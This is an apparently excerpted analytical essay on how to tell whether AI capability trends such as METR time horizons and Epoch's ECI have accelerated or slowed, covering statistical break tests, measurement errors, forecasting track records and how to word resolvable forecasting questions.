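Here n is the number of models, S is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of estimated quantities. The single line has two (a and b) and the joined segments have four (a, b, c and T). A lower BIC is better.

Suppose adding a break to the trend halves the squared error. With 12 models, about as many as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham had for OpenAI's loss, the better fit lowers the BIC by 12 × ln 2, or 8.3 points. The break's two extra parameters raise it by 2 × ln 12, or 5.0 points, so the BIC is about 3.3 points lower with the break. With 8 models, the better fit lowers the BIC by 5.55 points and the extra parameters raise it by 4.16, so the difference is only about 1.4 points.

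If both candidates seemed equally likely beforehand, a lead of D points gives odds of roughly e^(D/2) in favour of the break. The odds are about five to one with 12 models and two to one with 8. A forecaster who thinks only one trend in ten contains a break would put the chance of a real break here at about 37% with 12 models and 18% with 8.

The formula also assumes that each model is a separate piece of evidence. Two versions of the same base model tend to have similar scores, so the second adds little evidence. If 4 of the 12 models are near-copies of others, the evidence for a break is closer to what 8 models would provide.

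### Searching for the date

Sometimes a forecaster can fix the break date T in advance, for example at the release of the first reasoning model. More often, software tries every possible date and reports the one that fits best. Suppose there is no break, and each date has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. If ten dates gave independent results, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. The BIC's penalty for T reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it treats T as an ordinary parameter, even though T is undefined if there is no break.

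People also search for a break in ways that no formula accounts for, such as picking an index because its graph looks interesting, starting the series in a convenient year or leaving out a model that seems odd.

A better test is to predict data that played no part in the fit. In a study from April 2026, Epoch AI did this with expanding windows. For the ECI, the procedure works like this:

1. Fit each candidate curve to the models released up to June 2024.
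2. Extend the curves and measure how far they miss the scores of models from the next six months.
3. Add the next model to the fitted data and repeat.

One way to test whether a trend has broken is to fit a straight line and a bent curve to earlier models' results, then compare how well each predicts the next few models. A curve that bends to follow noise will usually have larger errors than the straight line. The test can't confirm a break until some time after it has happened, because it needs results from later models.

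METR's time horizons provide a real example. When METR published its original trend in 2025, it noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, instead of every seven. Only six models supported the idea, and the post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* describes it as speculative at that stage. Later models followed the faster trend, with horizons doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year instead of 3.3-fold. These models are much stronger evidence than the original six because nobody could have chosen the trend to fit models that didn't exist yet.

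### What Epoch AI found

Epoch AI applied its test to four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The results were similar when the analysis included only record-setting models, and when it included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

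Several other upward-bending curves also predicted well on individual measures, and most such candidates are smooth, with no break date. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it sped up on a particular date. People also chose to separate reasoning models from the rest after seeing how well reasoning models did, so testing on later data didn't remove hindsight entirely.

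WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, which makes a break hard to detect.

If the first explanation is right, the acceleration was partly specific to the work laboratories trained their models for. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Their agreement is good evidence of faster progress on that kind of work, but they overlap too much to count as three independent confirmations of faster progress in general.

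A separate analysis by Epoch AI estimates that growth in the ECI accelerated by 90% from April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% from October 2024. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the ECI's break, but it could still have caused the acceleration, because fitting joined line segments can date a break too early. Suppose the frontier rises by 8 points a year until September 2024, jumps by 3 points, and then rises by 15 a year. Joined segments can't jump, so the fitted break will fall near where the later line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one. That is 3/7 of a year, or about five months, before the jump.

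Some of the acceleration may really have come earlier, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, scored 130 in June 2024. That was 3.4 points above Claude 3 Opus's score from less than four months earlier, a rate of 11 points a year.

The early scores are too uncertain to settle whether the trend has broken. Epoch AI scores GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 125.8, with a confidence interval from 114.6 to 132.7. The best score rose by about 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 17 a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. But if GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of its interval, the earlier rate was 12 points a year, and most of the difference disappears. The full trend includes more than these three models, so an error in one score would affect it less, but the other models from that time also have wide intervals.

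### How a new leader bends the frontier

The frontier on these graphs is the best score of any company at each date. It can bend even if no company's rate of improvement changes. Suppose company A starts 12 points ahead of company B, but A improves by 6 points a year and B by 12. B catches up after two years, and the frontier then rises by 12 points a year instead of 6.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Frontier |
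| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 106 | 100 | 106 |
| 2 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 3 | 118 | 124 | 124 |
| 4 | 124 | 136 | 136 |

The frontier is the same series that two joined segments fitted exactly. Its rate doubles in year 2 only because the faster-improving company takes the lead, but a forecaster who had only the frontier column would look for a new method or a surge in compute. If every company keeps a constant pace, a change of leader can only make the frontier steeper, so it can produce a false acceleration but not a false slowdown.

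Revenue shows the same effect. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total's growth rate moved closer to Anthropic's. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing that fast now that it is so large.

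nostalgebraist's finding that OpenAI roughly doubled its rate of improvement in 2024, and Anthropic in late 2025, comes from separating the ECI by company. The industry's break of 2024 was really a break at OpenAI, which then led the field for long enough that its trend and the industry's were almost the same. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company's break, so it was also faster after both. It caught up and became the new frontier.

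The frontier advances at the leading company's rate, so the industry doesn't become four times as fast when two companies each double their own rates. For example, if OpenAI's rate doubles from 7 points a year to 14 in 2024, and Anthropic's doubles from 8 to 16 in late 2025, the frontier's rate rises only from 14 to 16 once Anthropic takes the lead, an increase of 14%.

People have mostly attributed the first break to reasoning training and the second to coding agents that help with AI research. A simpler explanation, suggested by nostalgebraist, is that large-scale reasoning training caused both. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about eight months before its trend changed. The explanation therefore works only if the company began large-scale reasoning training well after that release, and outsiders don't know whether it did.

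### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 tracks Anthropic's models, so a change in which company leads can't explain its main result. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

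METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The second range is wider because the confidence interval accounts for noise in the data but not the choice of method.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times the old rate. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Based on all the evidence, including some that Anthropic later redacted, METR settled on about twice the old rate and said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

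A one-time jump in scores can look like a faster rate of progress. Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of larger models, in 2026. A larger model might raise scores once, after which progress continues at the old rate. If the old rate is 15 points a year and the jump is 14 points, scores rise 29 points in the first year and 15 in the second. If the rate had doubled instead, they would rise 30 points in each year. With only a handful of models, these two cases are nearly impossible to tell apart at the end of the first year.

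Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a single jump at Mythos could explain the public models but not the unreleased ones that METR also saw. Adding the recent unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one (dprkay, 2026). The rate is 1.69 times the earlier one if the speedup starts ten weeks later, to allow time for researchers to benefit from the new model. In both versions, Anthropic sped up, but by less than METR's central estimate. The user guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has reached twice the old rate only recently.

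dprkay also points out that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and takes them to be different versions of the same base models. They differ from the public versions by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the current rate of 29 points a year. If that is right, they add less evidence than two new models would. The comment also raises the possibility that the whole break is noise, since the error bars are very large.

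*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with most of it, but says other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

If AI assistance is the cause, researchers should also be getting more work done. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how large that increase would have to be. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Capability depends on methods multiplied by training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the rate of capability progress requires methods to improve three times as fast. With other reasonable assumptions, Cotra puts the figure at two to three times.

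Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, doubling the rate of progress in methods takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

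The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because staff can only guess how fast they would work without AI. But a reported twofold speed-up would have been hard to reconcile with AI as the main cause. It is difficult for outsiders to investigate further because METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

### Errors in the measurements

Even a sound statistical test can find a break that comes from how progress is measured. The most familiar cause is a benchmark with scores near the maximum. Suppose a model's odds of solving a question multiply by 2.7 every half-year. If the first model scores 5%, its successors score 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The half-yearly gain rises from 7 points to 23, then falls back to 7. The raw scores would look like an acceleration followed by a plateau, although the odds improved at the same rate throughout.

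Indices such as the ECI correct for this by fitting an S-shaped curve to each benchmark and adding harder benchmarks as models near the maximum score on old ones. But as dprkay mentions, people design new benchmarks to suit current models, and developers train models with benchmarks in mind, so an index may tend to produce straight lines whatever the underlying rate of progress.

METR's horizons become harder to estimate when models solve most of the tasks. Suppose a suite's longest tasks take eight hours and a model completes 80% of them, so its odds of success are four to one. If the odds halve with every doubling of task length, the 50% horizon is 32 hours. If the odds instead fall by a factor of four with each doubling, the horizon is 16 hours. The suite has no tasks that long, so the estimate depends on the shape METR assumes for the curve.

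METR (2026) reported in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to such choices. Correcting one curve-fitting mistake shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, 20% equals about five weeks of progress, so this mistake could not have created the acceleration. But errors that mainly affect the newest models are dangerous because they change the slope at the end of the trend.

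Adding harder tasks fixes saturated benchmarks but makes old and new results harder to compare. By Zhao's count, METR's first public data release had 170 tasks and its second had 228, after METR dropped 15 and added 73. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explains that a horizon always depends on the mix of tasks and on the people whose completion times are used as the human baseline. If old models have results only on the old tasks and new models only on the new ones, a break at the changeover may come from the change in tasks. The safest remedy is to run some old models on the new tasks and fit the whole trend to one version of the task set.

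*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) questions how METR relates task length to difficulty. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes.

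A model therefore has to improve far less to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction matters most for models with horizons between about 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4. To check that the extra flexibility wasn't just capturing noise, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves to some families of tasks and predicted results on the others. Their method beat METR's on all 12 accuracy measures they used.

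They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, since the calculation doesn't use release dates. They also found that METR's horizons, after rescaling, almost coincide with their own estimates of each system's underlying ability. METR's graph may therefore be a good guide to how quickly ability has grown, even where its figures in minutes are wrong. Future horizons are more likely to mislead. If tasks of 30 to 100 hours turned out to be about equally difficult, as the 2- to 30-minute tasks are, a modest improvement could raise the horizon from 30 hours to 100 and look like a dramatic acceleration.

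The human times are uncertain too. METR usually averages the times of the people who completed a task, and estimates the time for some tasks that nobody completed. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Counting people's failed attempts, for example, would lengthen the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation.

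Misjudging every task's length by the same factor doesn't change the slope of METR's trend. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, and the whole trend moves up on a logarithmic graph without getting steeper. Only an error that varies with task length affects the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data can't rule out. Skilled people finish sooner, so METR would underestimate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional. If the long tasks should count as twice as long and the short ones are right, a rise from 1 hour to 16 was really a rise from 1 hour to 32. That is five doublings instead of four in the same period, so progress would have been faster than METR's trend implies.

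### Why loss broke its trend and the indices did not

The clearest disagreement between measures is in early 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that METR estimates the new rate at four to ten times the old one, depending on how METR fits the trend. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows a break then, though both would be expected to, since a better base model should also make the finished product more capable.

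Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December. They think models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason for longer before answering. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. Models can use tokens flexibly on the ECI and the MCI, so their scores reflect both the base model and this skill. OpenAI has relied on the base model and this skill in different proportions over time.

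An example with invented numbers shows how a break can vanish from the total:

| Period | Points a year from better base models | Points a year from better use of tokens | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2026 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| From 2026 | 7 | 7 | 14 |

The base models contribute seven times as much as before, yet the index rises at the same pace. This fits the period when OpenAI's reasoning models improved greatly while their losses barely changed. It also requires a coincidence, because progress in using tokens has to slow by about as much as progress in base models speeds up. That could happen if a laboratory moved researchers and compute from the first to the second, but the two changes would rarely cancel exactly.

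The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. METR or OpenAI could test it by making models answer with the same small number of tokens, so that scores depend mostly on the base model. If the hypothesis is right, a break should appear in early 2026. If none appears, the fall in loss on OpenAI's code may be weaker evidence of general ability than the company believes.

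Anthropic's loss curve supports the hypothesis only weakly. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may come from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. A faster fall looks like a sharper break when it follows a flat stretch, so the size of OpenAI's break partly reflects how little its base models had improved before 2026.

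## Telling a lasting change from a temporary plateau

Statistics can show that a trend has changed slope, but not whether the change will last. To judge that, a forecaster has to compare explanations that predict different things. There are four main ones:

1. Lasting shift: extra compute and data bring smaller gains than before, and progress comes mainly in reliability, robustness and generalisation.
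2. Temporary plateau: something has interrupted the old source of progress, which will later resume.
3. Continued gains from scale: capability keeps rising with compute, as it has since about 2020.
4. One general ability: whatever drives progress raises every quality together.

| Measurement | Lasting shift | Temporary plateau | Continued gains from scale | One general ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
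| Growth in compute | Slows, or continues with less effect | Often dips, then recovers | Stays fast, and capability follows it | No particular pattern |
| Fall in loss per unit of compute | Smaller than the scaling law predicts | Normal once the interruption ends | As the scaling law predicts, or better | No particular pattern |
| 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon | Rises | Flat | Flat | Flat, while both horizons lengthen |
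| Consistency across runs | Rises faster than the ECI | Flat | Rises when larger models arrive | Rises in step with the ECI |
| First-attempt scores on new types of task | Rise faster than the ECI | Flat | Rise when larger models arrive | Rise in step with the ECI |

The last two explanations can both be true, because more compute may be what raises the general ability.

More reliable models alone do not establish that AI progress has shifted away from scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons largely to greater reliability, but a rise in general ability would also make models more reliable and so lengthen their time horizons.

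The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is a better guide, and newer models still provide no evidence of a shift to reliability. The ratio was 0.18 for GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, Todd gives horizons of one hour at 80% success and 14 hours at 50%, a ratio of 0.07. But METR had few tasks long enough to measure a 14-hour horizon, so the ratio may not really have fallen.

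Consistency is easiest to judge on tasks where results vary between runs. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If developers made such a model more consistent but no more capable, it would succeed every time on the mixed third and still fail on the tasks it always failed.

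### Why the cause matters

A delay in getting chips can cause a temporary plateau that looks like the end of scaling. If a laboratory's new data centre opens nine months late, the next big training run starts late and scores stop rising. Once the chips arrive, progress should be unusually fast for a while because of the methods researchers found in the meantime. Progress can also speed up this way after a failed training run, and the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 may be an example.

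If developers have run out of good text, or extra compute no longer helps, the old pace won't return until somebody finds a new method, and nobody knows how long that will take. High costs can also cause a long slowdown. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expects scaling to slow after companies build 5-gigawatt data-centre campuses costing about $200 billion each, and to stay slow until revenue catches up.

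A slowdown at several laboratories at once suggests a shared cause, such as exhausted data or falling returns. If three laboratories each had an independent 10% chance of a failed run in a given year, the chance of all three failing that year would be one in a thousand. A shared cause isn't necessarily lasting, because a chip shortage would also affect every laboratory and would end once factories caught up.

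What follows a burst of progress also depends on its cause. When Anthropic's Mythos scored above the company's trend in spring 2026, Todd considered four explanations: luck, an unusually large increase in training compute, a general skill at long tasks, and AI making researchers more productive. He thought the first two most plausible. A one-time increase in compute brings forward gains that would have come later, so the next models should look disappointing. A forecaster who had mistaken the burst for a new trend would then report a plateau, although progress had only returned to the old trend.

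A slowdown is hard to predict from the shape of the curve. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve to the growth of time horizons because it has seen no evidence of slowing, and the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential. For example, if horizons followed an S-curve that levels off at 1,000 hours, their percentage growth rate at 27 hours would still be 97% of what it was at the start.

### How long a slowdown takes to show

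In December 2025 the leading ECI score was 154, according to a set of questions on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts. Suppose an index starts there and rises 15 points a year, and individual models score about 3 points (one standard deviation) above or below the trend. Then the pace halves to 7.5 points a year. The gap between the old trend and the new one grows by 7.5 points a year, so it takes

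6 / 7.5 = 0.8 years

or about ten months, for a typical leading model to be 6 points, or two standard deviations, below the old trend. Because of the scatter, a model released at that point has only an even chance of scoring that low. If the pace falls by a quarter instead of a half, the wait is 19 months.

A lower threshold would detect the slowdown sooner but raise more false alarms. Even at two standard deviations, a forecaster who checks ten models has about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Combining readings from several models works better. If a new leading model appears every two months, the slope of a line fitted to the readings since the slowdown is clearly lower than the old slope by the fourth model, after eight months. This assumes the forecaster knows the old trend exactly and when the slowdown began.

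A lasting change in time horizons can take longer to detect. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 5.5 times the estimate, or about 2.5 doublings. If the doubling time lengthened from 3.6 to 7.2 months, horizons would fall behind the old trend by half a doubling every 3.6 months. The gap would take about a year and a half to reach 2.5 doublings, at which point an estimate this uncertain could rule out the old trend.

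The interval is wide partly because few long tasks have measured human times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others.

METR's change of tasks can also make progress appear to slow when it hasn't. Opus 4.6's result was 12 hours, and nine months later Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours on harder tasks. Comparing the two directly gives a doubling time of about eight months instead of METR's 3.6 months.

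### Updating on two observations

Evidence that falls short of proof can still change a forecaster's odds. Suppose a forecaster thinks a lasting shift and one general ability are equally likely. The next record-setting models then have a higher ratio of 80% to 50% horizons. The forecaster judges that this result had a 60% chance under a lasting shift and a 20% chance under one general ability. Because it is three times as likely under a lasting shift, the odds of a shift rise from 1:1 to 3:1, which is a 75% probability.

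A second result shows that the same models are more consistent across runs. Taken alone, it might be 50% likely under a shift and 25% likely under one general ability, so it favours a shift by a factor of two. Multiplying this by the factor from the first result gives odds of 6:1 for a shift, or a probability of 86%.

That calculation is wrong if both results come from the same runs, because a drop in random failures would raise both numbers. The forecaster has to estimate how likely the second result is given the first. If that probability is 90% under a shift and 75% under one general ability, the second factor is 1.2. The odds rise to 3.6:1, a probability of 78%, so the second result adds 3 percentage points instead of 11. A different organisation's test on a different kind of task, such as first-week scores on ARC-AGI-4, would be much stronger evidence than another statistic from the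 same runs.

### Indicators that forecasters have proposed

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, by the writer Steve Newman in early 2025, lists public indicators meant to distinguish between two scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Newman defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity.

In the slow scenario, larger training runs bring little improvement, and reasoning models improve mainly on well-defined tasks with definite answers, which limits their effect on research. If such tasks make up half of a researcher's job and AI does them instantly, the researcher works only twice as fast. In the fast scenario, AI-generated training data works well, and compute can increasingly replace both human text and human researchers.

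Newman's indicators of the fast scenario were:

- Reasoning keeps improving and extends to tasks without clear right answers.
- Models handle work that requires finding information across a company, such as drafting a marketing campaign.
- Models make fewer silly mistakes and become harder to trick as their reasoning improves.
- Many people use agents in open environments, for tasks that last several hours or more.
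- Users find long tasks worth the wait and the cost.
- Adoption spreads beyond people who are willing to rearrange their work around AI.
- At least one larger model brings a broad advance, as GPT-4 did.
- Spending on data centres keeps growing by a constant factor.
- About one breakthrough a year is as important as reasoning models were.

Newman expected that if AGI was a few years away, there would be major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. By late 2026 spending was still climbing steeply and base models were improving again, but progress on work without clear answers was much harder to find.

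The list is less useful for separating the four explanations, because Newman designed it to show how fast AI is progressing rather than why. Heavy spending and wide adoption are compatible with all four. The indicator about mistakes and trickery is more informative. Robustness that improves without special training would fit one general ability, while a need for developers to work on it separately would fit a lasting shift. Newman expected robustness to improve mostly without special training, with some help from training against tricks.

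In spring 2026, Todd proposed a shorter list of indicators for detecting an acceleration: Mythos's 80% horizon, whether the next one or two big releases also beat the ECI trend, Anthropic's revenue growth, better estimates of how much AI helps researchers, and the price of renting compute. He included rental prices because companies will pay more for a chip if better software lets it do more valuable work. These prices had usually fallen about 30% a year, but they had just risen 30% in four months.

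Todd had estimated that Mythos would have an 80% time horizon of around 6 hours, but METR soon measured it at 3 hours 6 minutes. A forecaster relying on that result alone would have doubted that progress was accelerating, yet METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### What current forecasts imply about a slowdown

Few recent forecasts predict a slowdown outright, and those that do usually name a cause. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's latest doubling time suggests that growth hasn't slowed yet. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) predicted that slower growth in training compute and research staff would slow progress, not counting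 any speedup from AI systems that do research.

By November, members of the same group, the AI Futures Project, were forecasting the opposite. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's report on Anthropic to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that had been below 4% under even their most aggressive model. They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

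Traders on Manifold also thought a slowdown unlikely. In a March 2026 copy of the market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, they put the chance of a doubling time of six months or more at about 11%.

Some forecasts imply a slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The median expert expected it to reach 8 hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. That growth would take less than nine months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, and only about 17 months, until September 2027, even at the old doubling time of seven months. The experts' median implies slower growth than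 METR has measured in any period.

### Who expected too little

When forecasters have been wrong recently, they have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
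| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

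Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what those leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Todd's own early forecasts were too low partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast one continued. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) shows how unclear it was. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days so far that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. But a much faster rise, to 8-hour horizons by August, had seemed possible but hadn't happened. Greenblatt reasonably concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but not much.

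Not all forecasts of AI have been too low. Most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the combined forecasts in a survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped to write it, found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure later revised to 75%.

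Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this forecast was much too low. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though on different tasks.

The misses in Todd's table all come from the same 18 months and probably share causes, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones. They are a good reason not to assume that a fast trend will soon return to its old pace, but they don't show that it never will.

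### Wording a question that can be resolved

A vague question about a slowdown can produce opposite answers from the same data. Manifold's 2025 market *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* was about whether the doubling time would exceed six months for at least four months before 2026. One trader compared GPT-5 with o3, the previous record holder, calculated a doubling time of 6.5 months and thought the answer was yes. Another thought it was no, because GPT-5 had more than doubled the record Claude 3.7 Sonnet had held less than six months earlier. The market's creator later had to specify the success rate and the method of calculation.

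The 2026 question avoids most of these problems. It is resolved by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon for every record-setting model of the previous 12 months and converting the slope to a doubling time. Its rules also cover the possibility that METR replaces its tasks with a comparable set, and they name Eli Lifland as the judge. The result still depends heavily on the first few models in the window, and METR can revise their scores.

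A measure can also become unusable before a forecasting question about it closes. A comment on Manifold's *Best METR time horizons in 2026* reports a rough poll of about a dozen METR staff, who gave around a 60% chance that a question about the year-end horizon would have an unambiguous answer. A fixed formula can help. Anthony (2018), in *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the value, at the end of 2021, of an index defined in the question. It resolved at −0.5, and the community had forecast −0.632.

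Identifying a change of regime also means asking what caused it. According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI, rather than more compute, as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while the company said only that it "may imminently" do so. Even the full evidence might not settle this, because METR says much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

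It is therefore better to ask about the cause separately and let a panel decide. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used a hypothetical expert panel to compare models' economic value, instead of relying on pretraining loss. A forecaster could divide a question about a lasting shift into three:

1. Will the best ECI score rise by less than 22.5 points between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028?
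2. Will the median ratio of 80% to 50% horizons among the record-setting models of 2028 be at least 1.5 times the ratio for 2026, with METR measuring both years on the same tasks?
3. Will at least five of seven named experts attribute any slowdown mainly to lower returns from compute and data at several laboratories, rather than to delays or failed runs?

The 22.5-point threshold comes from the earlier example. At 15 points a year, the index rises 30 points in two years, and at half that pace it rises 15. With a scatter of 3 points in each of the two readings, a threshold midway between these rises gives the wrong answer about 4% of the time, whether or not the pace has halved. Requiring a rise of less than 7.5 points in each year would miss five out of six real halvings, because noise would usually push one of the two years above the limit.

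A one-year stall also won't affect a two-year total if the laboratories then catch up. If progress resumes at the old pace without making up the lost ground, the total would wrongly suggest a lasting slowdown, which is one reason to ask the panel about causes. The ECI scores for both dates should come from the same edition of the index, because Epoch AI's estimates for old models can change as it adds benchmarks. If METR no longer measures both horizons in 2028, the second question should be void, since a missing measurement isn't evidence that reliability failed to improve.
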